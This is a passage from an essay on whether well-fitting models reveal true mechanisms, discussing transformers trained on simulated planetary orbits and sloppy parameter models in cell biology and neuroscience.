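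Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks across the sciences reflects something deep about the structure of nature. That success probably does show that many natural patterns have short descriptions, but this is a very general fact that leaves most questions about a particular system open. For example, Asaph Hall's law of gravitation was simple, but the Moon's motion ruled it out.

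## Neural networks trained on planetary orbits

Researchers can test the argument about surplus parameters on simulated planets because they know which law produced the data. They train a network to predict the planets' motion, then examine its internals to see whether it uses Newton's law of gravitation or something else.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) started the current debate with an experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of bin numbers and an orbit became a list of tokens, like the words of a sentence. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the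 next position in each list from the earlier ones.

On systems left out of the training, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was still about a thousandth of the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is.

The network was also not overparameterised. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens, more than 180 for each parameter. Successive positions on one orbit are not independent observations, so it is fairer to count only the numbers needed to describe each system. Once the star's mass is known, four numbers describe an orbit in a plane: its size, elongation, orientation and starting point. With an average of five and a half planets, that makes about 23 numbers per system, including the star's mass.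 The total is 230 million, still about twice the number of parameters. If this network has the wrong structure, a shortage of data relative to parameters is unlikely to be the reason.

### The inductive bias probe

Good predictions do not show how a network makes them. To find out which functions the network favoured, Vafa and colleagues gave it too few examples and observed how it filled the gaps. They based this method, which they call an inductive bias probe, on the no-free-lunch theorem.

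In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity, and it determines their future motion. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks, in each of which the network had to learn a simple function of the state from 100 examples. For each task, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the network, continuing its training on the new examples from the parameters it already had. They designed the tasks to create the situation that premise 2 describes. With 109 million parameters and 100 examples, each copy was extremely overparameterised, so its predictions for other orbits depended heavily on the network's inductive bias.

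They then compared pairs of orbits. Write *m*(*x*) for a fine-tuned copy's prediction for orbit *x*. For two orbits *x* and *x*′, one can calculate

average over the 100 tasks of (*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′))²

and do the same for a comparison model that receives the true state. A network that extrapolates from the state should give similar outputs for two orbits whenever the comparison model does. This network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

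The group's work on the board game Othello suggests that such networks may instead retain only what they need to make their predictions. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed a legal next move, a task that doesn't require knowing the whole board. When the group fine-tuned one of them to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but frequently in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

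### Five samples and five laws

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the network had learned gravity. They fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. Then they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and looked for a formula that described its predictions.

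They found the formulas by symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of given ingredients for a formula that is both accurate and short. The ingredients here were the planet's mass *m*₁, the star's mass *m*₂, their distance *r*, and operations such as addition, multiplication, sines and reciprocals. The correct answer was *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The group ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, including

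*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

and

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

The first does not even depend on the distance.

As a check, they built a comparison model that knew the true state of each system. To predict a force, it looked up the two labelled cases with the most similar states and averaged their forces. It contained no physics, but symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples. Symbolic regression could therefore find the law when the predictions were good enough.

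Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the network did not follow Newton's law. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the network's predictions are bad, the formula will fit their errors. A number like 8569.2 inside a sine looks more like a product of the search than something the network computes.

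The comparison model also had an advantage, because it received the planet's mass as an input. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000 in the simulation. But a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the mass of a light planet is almost impossible to infer from its path around a heavy star. The transformer had only two labelled points from each test system to infer it from.

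This can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the group had rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the planet's mass did not matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both move noticeably and the masses can in principle be worked out from the motion. Symbolic regression then gave *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which at least rises with one mass and falls with distance, but is still not Newton's law.

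### Whether the data could separate Newton from Kepler

Vafa and colleagues describe their question as whether a network can get from Kepler, who found the shapes of the orbits, to Newton, who explained them. But their simulation left out the attraction between planets, and they calculated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation,

*M* = *E* − *e* sin *E*

Here *M* is an angle that grows steadily with time, *e* is the eccentricity, and *E* is another angle that gives the planet's place on its ellipse. If *a* is half the long axis, the coordinates along the two axes of the ellipse, measured from the star, are

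*x* = *a*(cos *E* − *e*), *y* = *a*√(1 − *e*²) sin *E*

This calculation uses no force, but Newton's law would give the same positions because it implies Kepler's laws for one planet and a much heavier star. It also implies a fixed relation between the periods and distances of planets around the same star, which Kepler had already found. A network that continued every ellipse perfectly would make no errors, so no held-out position from this simulation could be evidence for Newton over Kepler.

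Astronomers found much of their evidence for universal gravitation in small departures from Kepler's ellipses, but the simulation had no such departures. Some would have been large enough for the network to detect. Jupiter pulls Saturn off its ellipse by up to a degree, or about 0.17 AU, which is a dozen bins of about 0.014 AU each. The drift of Uranus that led astronomers to Neptune was only about 0.011 AU, less than the width of one bin.

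The training data contained no evidence for Newton's account that Kepler's could not explain equally well, so the network did not overlook any. Its poor force predictions still show that it did not use a force law when it adapted to new tasks, but not that a transformer could never arrive at one. Vafa makes the same distinction in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, where he says the group asked only whether such models had gone from making predictions to forming world models so far.

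### How memory length selects a description

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* what a transformer would need in order to learn forces. They used a simpler simulation, with one planet, a star of fixed mass and a single time step, and added three assumptions.

The first was that space is smooth. In the original network, neighbouring bins start out unrelated, and the network has to learn from the data that they are close together. Liu and colleagues checked how well it had learned this with a linear probe, a linear regression that tries to predict a quantity from a network's internal numbers while the network stays fixed. The probe recovered the coordinates of the bins with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such inaccurate coordinates make it hard for the network to calculate a distance, and harder still to calculate its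 square.

More data would improve the map, but slowly. In small trials on simple waves, the shortfall 1 − *R*² was proportional to *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates directly instead of binning them.

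That caused another difficulty. When the network predicted many steps ahead, it built on its own earlier predictions, and small errors grew until the planet fell into the star or flew away. The second assumption was therefore that past positions may be slightly wrong. The group added random errors to them during training, which made the network much more stable. With a suitable amount of this noise, it predicted better than the best networks with bins at every training set size the group tried.

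The third assumption was a short memory. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. In this simulation the acceleration is 1/*r*² and the time step is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one time step earlier. A straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987), and the exact position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A network that sees only two positions can predict well this way, and the only difficult thing it has to calculate is the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass.

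A network that sees a hundred positions has an alternative. Every point on an ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies

*r* = *p* − *Ax* − *By*

for some fixed numbers *p*, *A* and *B*. Three exact positions are enough to determine them, and with a hundred the network can average out the errors. It can then continue the curve without calculating a force.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity, and took the best result from any layer of the network.

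| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 is fairly high, so each network also held some information of the other kind, but it leaves about a hundred times as much variation unexplained as 0.999 does. Memories of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

The modeller's choice of memory length therefore decided which structure the network learned, much as we would expect from premise 3. But Liu and colleagues had not built the force into the network. A short memory amounts to the assumption that the next position depends only on the recent past, which doesn't involve stars, masses or inverse squares. If the simulated force had fallen off as the cube of the distance, a network with the same memory would have needed to calculate a different acceleration to predict well.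 The assumption favoured one kind of description, but the details came from the data. Both descriptions were also true of the simulated planets, which moved on ellipses and accelerated towards the star.

It is less clear that someone who did not already know the answer would have chosen a memory of two. Liu and colleagues chose it because Newton's equation of motion needs only two successive positions. Networks with longer memories predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attributed to greater robustness to noise. In the two-position formula, any error in the current position counts double. A modeller who chose the memory with the best held-out predictions would have ended up with ellipses.

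### Whether the force was there before fine-tuning

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) think that Vafa and colleagues damaged the network by testing it. They repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared two ways of reading out the force on 50 test sets that differed from the training data. A linear probe on the unaltered network gave forces that correlated 0.91 with the true ones. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the force was considerably easier to read from the network than from the positions.

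They also found a possible reason for the damage. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the network could reduce its error on that data without keeping everything it had learned from more varied systems. After fine-tuning, a planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the neurons that had changed most.

This is a serious objection to treating fine-tuning as a neutral measurement, but the comparison was not quite even. Internò and colleagues trained their probe on 10,000 trajectories, and some of the gap may come from the narrow fine-tuning data rather than from fine-tuning itself. They also overstate their recovery of the inverse-square law. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output was 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover sine term, and the two simpler formulas they list contain no 1/*r*² term. On the real solar system, the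 probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its forces for Uranus were wrong by about 70%.

A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, close to the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found with a long memory. Both results suggest that a network trained only to predict positions holds rough information about force, even without the kind of assumptions Liu and colleagues make. In the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, they write that a network cannot learn the underlying law without such assumptions, which may be true of the exact law.

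It also doesn't follow that the network uses this information. The force in these simulations depends on the positions and masses, so if a network represents the positions in enough detail, a probe may be able to read off the force even if no later step of the network's calculation depends on it. Vafa and colleagues similarly argue that a probe cannot be used to tell which of several readable quantities a network relies on. For this reason, a study of transformers trained on oscillators, described by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, used two causal criteria as well as two correlational ones. A causal test for gravity would alter the internal numbers that represent the force and check whether the predicted path changes accordingly. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report such a test. Still, it is hard to see how the network with a memory of two could predict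 so well without calculating something equivalent to the acceleration.

The most recent follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), trained transformers of about 109 million parameters on 100,000 orbits, and trained some of them to output the planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. This lowered the mean squared error of long forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU. The improvement doesn't show that the network had come closer to Newton's law of gravitation. Constant angular momentum means that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which is Kepler's second law, and it holds for any force that points at the star, however that force varies with distance.

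Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on 25 force readings per orbit, adjusting all the parameters as Vafa and colleagues had. The agreement between predicted and true force directions, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.34 for the plain network and 0.54 for one that used positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective linking a planet's successive positions. This result rests on a single pretraining run, but it shows that fine-tuning does not always erase a network's information about the force.

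More accurate forecasts did not always have more realistic physics. In the network with relative positions, the extra objective cut the position error by about a third, but the angular momentum, which should have stayed constant, drifted 60% more. When Christou and colleagues added another planet, the forecasts got worse even though the new planet exerted no pull on the first. This is not surprising, since these networks had trained only on single planets, but someone who understood the system would have known that the first planet's orbit should stay the same.

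### Building in Newton's laws of motion

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) had already extracted the correct law from a network, but gave the network much more help. The data were 30 years of positions, at half-hour intervals, for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network took their separation and one adjustable number per body, and calculated a force. The model then applied an equal and opposite force to the other body, which is Newton's third law. To get each body's acceleration, it added up the forces on the body and divided by that body's adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, so the adjustable number had to act as a mass.

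Lemos and colleagues fitted the masses and the small network's parameters together. They then ran symbolic regression on the small network alone. The program tried more than 100 million formulas, and Newton's law of gravitation scored best. The masses learned in training were off by about 9% on average. When they replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%, and the calculated orbits followed the true ones more closely than the network's had.

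The largest errors were in the masses of bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Lemos and colleagues call these masses unidentifiable, because a body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. In the main simulation of Vafa and colleagues, planets did not attract each other, so their masses were largely unidentifiable too.

Newton's laws of motion do not contain the inverse-square law of gravity, so Lemos and colleagues had to get it from the data. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates them from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so the data already reflected the law and the result was not an independent discovery of gravity. Lemos and colleagues present it as a check that their method can recover a law, and stress that it depended on Newton's second and third laws and on spherical symmetry.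 Choices such as using the logarithm of the distance also made the learning easier. They add that repeating the training from different starting points does not give proper uncertainties for the masses, and that the score used to balance a formula's accuracy against its length is open to debate.

This case is better evidence against premise 4 than it may look. Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into the model as assumptions, but people have tested those laws on many things besides planets. This outside knowledge let the researchers interpret parts of a flexible model as forces and masses, and check the masses against known values.

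### Knowing what to look for

In all of these studies, the researchers already knew the answer. Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation that their test needs a proposed theory to compare the network with, and cannot by itself identify what the network uses instead. Liu and colleagues describe a similar limitation of linear probes, which find a quantity only if someone thinks to look for it. They could find ellipses in the long-memory network because Kepler had described planetary orbits as ellipses four centuries earlier.

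Symbolic regression needs less guidance because nobody has to supply the formula, but somebody still has to choose its inputs. Lemos and colleagues gave the program distances and masses, and had designed their model so that one part would correspond to a force. If an astronomer in 1900 had trained a transformer on the positions of Mercury, they could have probed it for the pull of Venus or for Hall's exponent, but nobody would have known to probe for the curvature of spacetime.

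## Cell and neuron models with more free parameters than measurements

Cell biologists often build models from parts they can name. They write an equation for each kind of molecule, and each parameter is meant to represent the rate of a particular reaction, whereas a single weight in a transformer has no known physical counterpart. But even when we know what a parameter is meant to represent, its fitted value is informative only if the measurements could have ruled out other values.

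### Two models of a cell's clock

*Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the clock that times cell division in *Xenopus* frog embryos. The cell builds up a protein called cyclin B, which activates an enzyme. Once enough of the enzyme is active, it pushes the cell into division and switches on APC/C, a protein complex that breaks cyclin B down. APC/C stays on until cyclin B has fallen well below the level that switched it on. Then APC/C switches off, and cyclin B builds up again.

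The detailed model follows five changing quantities and has 13 free parameters. Two of these are the rates at which the cell makes and destroys cyclin, and the other 11 describe reactions among the proteins that form the switch. The small model replaces those proteins with one curve, which gives the activity of APC/C at each level of enzyme activity. Biologists had already measured this curve by holding cyclin at fixed levels, which leaves the small model with three free parameters.

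Both models can produce a 40-minute cycle. To find out how much the period constrains the two cyclin rates, Gelens and colleagues scanned a range of rate pairs and checked, for each pair, whether any values of the remaining parameters gave a period of 39 to 41 minutes. About 85% of the pairs met this condition in the detailed model, compared with about 2% in the small one.

A much cruder clock shows where the difference comes from. Suppose cyclin rises at a steady rate *s* from a lower threshold *L* to an upper threshold *U*, then decays at rate *d* back to *L*. If we ignore the cyclin made during the decay,

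period = (*U* − *L*)/*s* + ln(*U*/*L*)/*d*

With thresholds of 20 and 60 units, a synthesis rate of 2 units per minute and a decay rate of 0.055 per minute, the rise and fall each take 20 minutes. If synthesis were twice as fast, the rise would take only 10 minutes, and the decay rate would have to drop to 0.037 per minute to keep the period at 40 minutes. So if the thresholds have been measured, the period allows only one decay rate for each synthesis rate. But if the thresholds are free, doubling both of them exactly cancels the faster synthesis, and the decay rate can stay the same. The period then gives no information about the synthesis rate by itself.

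Gelens and colleagues accept that the comparison is unequal, because the small model had an extra measurement, the curve, but they think the inequality is instructive. The curve is one of the small model's components, so measuring it constrains that model directly. In the detailed model, the curve results from all 11 internal parameters, and many combinations of them produce the same curve. Fitting the detailed model to the measured curve as well would therefore leave another large set of equally good settings.

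This reply is right about the 11 internal parameters, but it doesn't explain the gap between 85% and 2%, which concerns the two cyclin rates. In the crude clock, the period depends on the thresholds, regardless of how many reactions set them. If the detailed model had to reproduce the measured curve, the period would probably restrict its cyclin rates almost as tightly as in the small model. The restriction would be slightly looser because the curve doesn't determine how fast the switch works. Gelens and colleagues don't report a scan with that constraint. Their comparison is better evidence that the extra measurement helps than that ten extra parameters do harm.

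### Stiff and loose combinations

In the fruit bill, some changes to the prices had no effect at all on the total. In biological models, the corresponding changes usually have a small effect. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, use a two-parameter example that makes this easy to see. A sample contains equal amounts of two substances that decay at different rates, and an instrument records only the total:

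total = e^(−θ₁*t*) + e^(−θ₂*t*)

| Decay rates (θ₁, θ₂) | Total at time 1 | Total at time 2 | Total at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.736 | 0.271 | 0.100 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.666 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| (0.9, 1.1) | 0.739 | 0.276 | 0.104 |

Raising both rates by 0.1 changes a reading by as much as 0.07, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes it by about 0.005 at most. If the instrument has errors of about 0.01, the readings constrain the sum of the two rates fairly well but barely constrain their difference. On a graph with one rate on each axis, the pairs that fit well fill a long, thin, roughly elliptical region. Physicists call its short direction stiff and its long direction sloppy.

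Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found this pattern in all 17 published models they examined. The models covered daily rhythms, metabolism, signalling and other processes, and had between about ten and more than 200 parameters. In all but one, the longest direction was more than a thousand times as long as the shortest. The lengths in between were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so no clear cutoff separated the important combinations from the rest. Most combinations also mixed many parameters, so a biologist could not simply sort the rates into important and unimportant ones.

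More data of the same kind would not have helped much. Gutenkunst and colleagues assumed that each model had the right structure and that the modeller had 100 times as many readings as parameters, each with a 10% error. They calculated that in most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%, even though none of the models would count as overparameterised with that much data.

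They nevertheless regard sloppiness as mostly good news. Kevin Brown and colleagues had earlier fitted a 48-parameter model of growth signals in rat cells to 68 data points. Every parameter's 95% confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model gave a tight prediction of how active the protein ERK would be if a drug blocked one branch of the signalling pathway, because the parameters could vary widely only in combinations that hardly affected the result.

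Getting that prediction by measuring the rates one by one would have been much harder. According to Gutenkunst and colleagues, a biologist would have to measure all 24 relevant rates to within 25%. If one were known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would usually be too vague to use. They advise modellers to focus on the quality of their predictions rather than the values of their parameters.

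Gelens and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics, that a model can forecast reliably and still be uninformative about causes. If the output hardly depends on most combinations of parameters, reproducing it is almost no evidence about the values of those combinations, and therefore little evidence about whether the model's mechanism is the one in the cell.

That division is too sharp for Brown's model. Blocking a branch of a pathway is an intervention, and knowing what an intervention will do is a large part of understanding a system. The model provided that knowledge even though none of its rates was reliable. But Gutenkunst and colleagues point out that one pathway in a model, with suitably adjusted parameters, may stand in for two parallel pathways in the cell. The model could then correctly predict the effect of a drug that blocks both pathways but be wrong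 about a drug that blocks only one.

### Why a simple theory can fit a complicated system

The decaying sample also helps explain why simple theories succeed so often. Suppose it contains any number of substances instead of two, in any proportions, and the total starts at 1. If a fraction *x* of some substance is left after one hour, then *x*² is left after two hours and *x*³ after three. The hourly readings are therefore averages of *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on over the whole sample.

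The first reading could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose it is 0.5. The second must then lie between 0.25, if every substance halves each hour, and 0.5, if half the sample vanishes at once and the rest never decays. Whatever the earlier readings are, they leave a range at most 1/4 wide for the second reading, 1/16 for the third, 1/64 for the fourth and 1/256 for the fifth. These limits are the same for three substances as for a thousand. With errors of 0.01, a fifth reading adds almost nothing if the first four values are already known accurately.

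Quinn and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. They treat each possible set of readings as a point in a space with one dimension per reading. All the sets of readings that a model can produce form a shape in this space, which they call the model manifold. In many fields this shape is long in one direction, much shorter in the next, and shorter still in each one after that. For models fitted by least squares, they report proofs that the shape must be this thin if the predictions are smooth enough.

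Simpler models lie on the edges of the ribbon. In the example with two substances, both substances decay at the same rate on one edge, and one substance vanishes immediately on another. The models on each edge have one parameter fewer than the full model. Where the ribbon is thin, a point in the middle is close to an edge, so a simpler model gives nearly the same predictions. Quinn and colleagues describe classical physics as lying on such edges, where relativistic or quantum effects are absent.

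This explanation weakens one reason for preferring small models. If extra parameters can hardly widen the range of predictions, they do little harm to prediction. Quinn and colleagues say a smaller model may still be better because people can understand it, but not because the larger one will overfit.

It also makes the success of a small model less informative than it looks. A mixture of three substances can exactly match the first four readings from any sample, so it would predict the fifth to within 0.004 even if the sample contained a thousand substances. A chemist who fitted three would get definite decay rates, but those rates might not belong to any substance in the sample. A model with few parameters can therefore have identifiable parameter values even if the things those parameters are named after don't exist.

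### One rhythm from many circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a nerve circuit instead of fitting a single model. The circuit is a small group of neurons in the lobster that produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. In their simplified version, three neurons fire in turn and affect one another through seven synapses. The researchers combined five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each synapse, from no connection to one strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. The simulations took several months.

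They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of the cycle and of each neuron's burst. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Every combination of neurons could produce the rhythm with some set of synapses, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested. Even under a stricter criterion, which kept only circuits within 10% of one chosen rhythm on every feature, hundreds usually remained, and most synapses still varied over the whole range.

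A biologist who recorded only the rhythm could therefore not work out the strengths of the synapses. Prinz and colleagues favour the explanation that lobsters really do differ this much, rather than that the method is defective. Earlier experiments had found that the electric currents through the membrane of the same neuron differed severalfold between animals. An animal needs a working rhythm more than any particular synapse strength, so a change in one part of the circuit can make up for a change in another. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined this conclusion using their own experiments and models, and questioned whether a database of simulations is suited to such problems.

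The simulation shows which circuits would work, not which ones lobsters have, so it can't establish how much synapse strengths vary between animals. Each synapse in a given lobster has one strength at any moment. If that strength can't be inferred from the rhythm, the data are insufficient, whether or not other lobsters have different strengths. Finding out whether they do requires electrode measurements from several lobsters. The measured currents show that some of the variation is real, but they don't confirm that synapses differ by a factor of a hundred. Real circuits also have to produce other rhythms when chemical signals reach them, and Prinz and colleagues note that testing the simulated circuits for this could rule out many of them.

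If the variety is real, averaging over animals can mislead. Suppose a rhythm appears only when the strengths of two synapses multiply to 9. An animal with strengths of 1 and 9 has the rhythm, and so does one with 9 and 1, but a model with the average strengths, 5 and 5, does not.

The seventh synapse, however, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits. Experiments had already found that it is weak in real animals. The 452,516 successful circuits were much better evidence for a weak synapse than any one of them would have been alone, because the search had also included circuits where this synapse was strong, and almost all of those had failed.

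### Measuring something else

The most direct remedy, as the frog clock suggests, is to measure a different kind of quantity. This can help even if the total amount of data stays the same. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, studied models in which a neural network calculates how fast some quantity changes. In one test, they fitted a model with 33 parameters to data from a simulated oscillator. When all the readings came from one experiment, the least certain parameter had a confidence interval of 881%. Splitting the same number of readings between two experiments with different starting positions reduced it to 278%.

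White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, explain how this remedy can fail. Every biological model leaves something out, and the omissions may not matter in the experiments already done. An experiment chosen to reveal the loose parameter combinations may also reveal the effect of the omissions, and the model then stops fitting. This is a setback for anyone who wanted the parameter values, but it may be the most useful result available for finding out whether the mechanism is right. Uranus's departure from its calculated orbit was useful to Le Verrier in a similar way, because he used it to predict the position of Neptune.

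### Intervening on the system

More observations cannot settle some questions, because two different mechanisms would produce the same data. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) gives an example with simulated patients in which a drug lowers blood pressure. A regression of pressure on dose alone makes the drug appear to raise it, because patients who get larger doses also tend to have higher pressure for other reasons. Adjusting for the factor that influences both dose and pressure recovers the true effect.

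Van Aalst and colleagues then add a variable that the drug does not affect but that shares hidden causes with both the dose and the pressure. This variable is a collider, and adjusting for it can create an association where there is no causal link. (If a hospital admits people who have either of two unrelated diseases, its patients with one will tend not to have the other.) With the collider included, the regression fits better than all the others but again has the wrong sign. When they put the result into a model of blood flow, the model predicts that a larger dose would raise the pressure. Giving randomly chosen patients a larger dose would expose the mistake.

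Intervention can also reveal how a system works when nobody can observe its parts directly. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) simulates three theories of how a group of neurons reaches a decision, all of which can produce the same recordings. In the first, the group's activity settles at a single resting point unless an input pushes it away. In the second, the group adds up its inputs and holds the total. In the third, the group's activity falls into one of two stable states.

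Tolle and colleagues occasionally set hidden variables in the simulation to chosen values and fitted models to the resulting recordings. A model that allowed nonlinear changes recovered the correct behaviour for all three theories. They also proved that, under certain conditions, interventions determine everything about the hidden variables except their order, scale and zero point. One condition is that, for any two hidden variables, some intervention sets one but not the other.

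Interventions were not enough without a suitable model. A linear model trained on the same data recovered the first two theories but merged the two stable states of the third into one, because no linear model can have two. The simulations were also idealised. Tolle and colleagues then predicted how recorded brain activity in monkeys and people would respond to new electrical stimulation, but they could check only their predictions, because nobody knows the true mechanism in those brains.

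### Simplifying the model in steps

Gelens and colleagues recommend comparing a large model with successively simpler versions of itself. If removing a component makes the behaviour under study disappear, the component was necessary in the model; otherwise, a simpler explanation may be enough. They cite simulations of the cell's internal skeleton, in which hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins follow a few rules. Since experiments on single molecules can measure the parameters, researchers can vary them systematically to test, for example, whether star-shaped arrangements of filaments need motors or only passive links.

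Quinn and colleagues describe an automatic procedure for simplifying such models. It varies the combination of parameters that the data constrain least until it reaches the nearest edge of the ribbon of possible predictions, where some parameter typically goes to zero or infinity. It then removes that parameter, fits the smaller model and repeats. For some models of cells and power networks, the procedure produced the same simplifications that experienced scientists had devised.

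A successful reduction shows which details a modeller can summarise, but not which parts an experimenter could remove from the cell. The small model of the frog clock works without the switch proteins, and Gelens and colleagues would say that these proteins are not causally responsible at this level of explanation. However, the proteins produce the curve that the small model takes as given, and a cell without them would presumably have no such switch.

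Reduction also helps when part of the model is a neural network. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto trained a standard network with 1,362 parameters on 2,500 readings from their oscillator. Its errors for the two measured quantities were 7% and 8%, and rose to 12% and 14% when the oscillator started from a new position. A network with 32 parameters, chosen partly for how well the data determined them, had errors below 1% on the training data and about 4% from the new position. Overfitting alone can't explain the difference, because the large network also fitted its training data worse. Some of the gain may come from differences in how the two networks were trained.

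In the 33-parameter model, removing small and uncertain parameters lowered the widest confidence interval from 278% to 84%. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the worst-determined parameters are no longer included. Removing them also assumes that they are zero, and they could matter again in a new experiment, as Castro and colleagues warned about their bacteria.

### Reporting every model that fits

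When neither a new measurement nor a simpler model is available, modellers can still report all the good fits they find. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, do this for equations in which a small neural network replaces one unknown reaction rate. Because different network weights can give the same function, they test whether the data determine the function rather than the weights. They typically collect between 100 and 200 good fits from different starting values and plot the resulting curves together. The data do not determine the function where the curves spread apart.

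Their results are fairly encouraging. Replacing a known formula with a network sometimes made little difference to how well the data determined the other parameters, and requiring the function to rise steadily, where biologists had reason to expect this, helped considerably. Van Aalst and colleagues warn that the flexible part of the model may compensate for errors in the equations around it, so that the fit no longer tests those equations. Gelens and colleagues make a similar point about symbolic regression and other methods that discover equations from data. These methods make it easier to produce candidate models, but not to tell from the data which is best.

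Agreement among the fits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models may all share a mistake about which molecules affect which, just as the training runs on the fruit bill all used the same penalty. Van Aalst and colleagues therefore want modellers to vary the connections as well as the parameters, and to report the range of predictions for the outcome that matters, such as the effect of a planned treatment. That range also shows which experiment is worth doing next.

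### Whole-cell models

The largest models of this kind try to include everything in a cell. The first, published in 2012, simulates the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* through a complete cell cycle, including its metabolism, genes and growth. Gelens and colleagues think such models have so far provided little biological understanding. They have thousands of parameters, many with values taken from other organisms, and researchers have mostly not worked out why the simulations behave as they do.

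Building these models was still useful because it forced biologists to account for every molecule, which exposed gaps in the measurements and contradictions between different laboratories' results. A finished simulation also shows that a large body of measurements can be made consistent.

Gelens and colleagues call their criticism contingent because it concerns what people have done with whole-cell models so far, not what such models could ever provide. Biologists have analysed smaller models of the cell cycle for decades and worked out what controls the timing and where the behaviour changes abruptly, whereas whole-cell models are little more than a decade old. A large model may even have to come first, because biologists need a model to simplify before they can find out which details are safe to drop.

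Sloppiness gives some reason to think that this is possible. Nobody will ever map the whole parameter space, because one simulation can take hours and trying just two values for each of 1,000 parameters would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs. But changing the parameters one at a time takes only about 1,000 runs, and Gutenkunst and colleagues used the same kind of information to find the stiff combinations in their 17 models. At ten hours per run, a hundred computers would finish in just over four days, though each run would have to be repeated because of chance events in the simulated cell. The results would describe the model only near one setting of its parameters, and many of the values in that setting come from other species.

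This kind of analysis would show which few combinations of parameters control the simulated cell. Biologists would then have to measure those combinations in the real cell. Gelens and colleagues expect each process added to a model to introduce new parameters faster than experiments can constrain them, and more computing power will not change that.

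## Whether better prediction costs understanding

Modellers in biology disagree about the value of a model that predicts well but has unreliable parameters. People often describe this kind of disagreement as a trade-off between prediction and understanding, but the phrase covers at least three different claims:

- Accurate models are harder for a person to grasp.
- The model that predicts best may not be the one closest to the truth.
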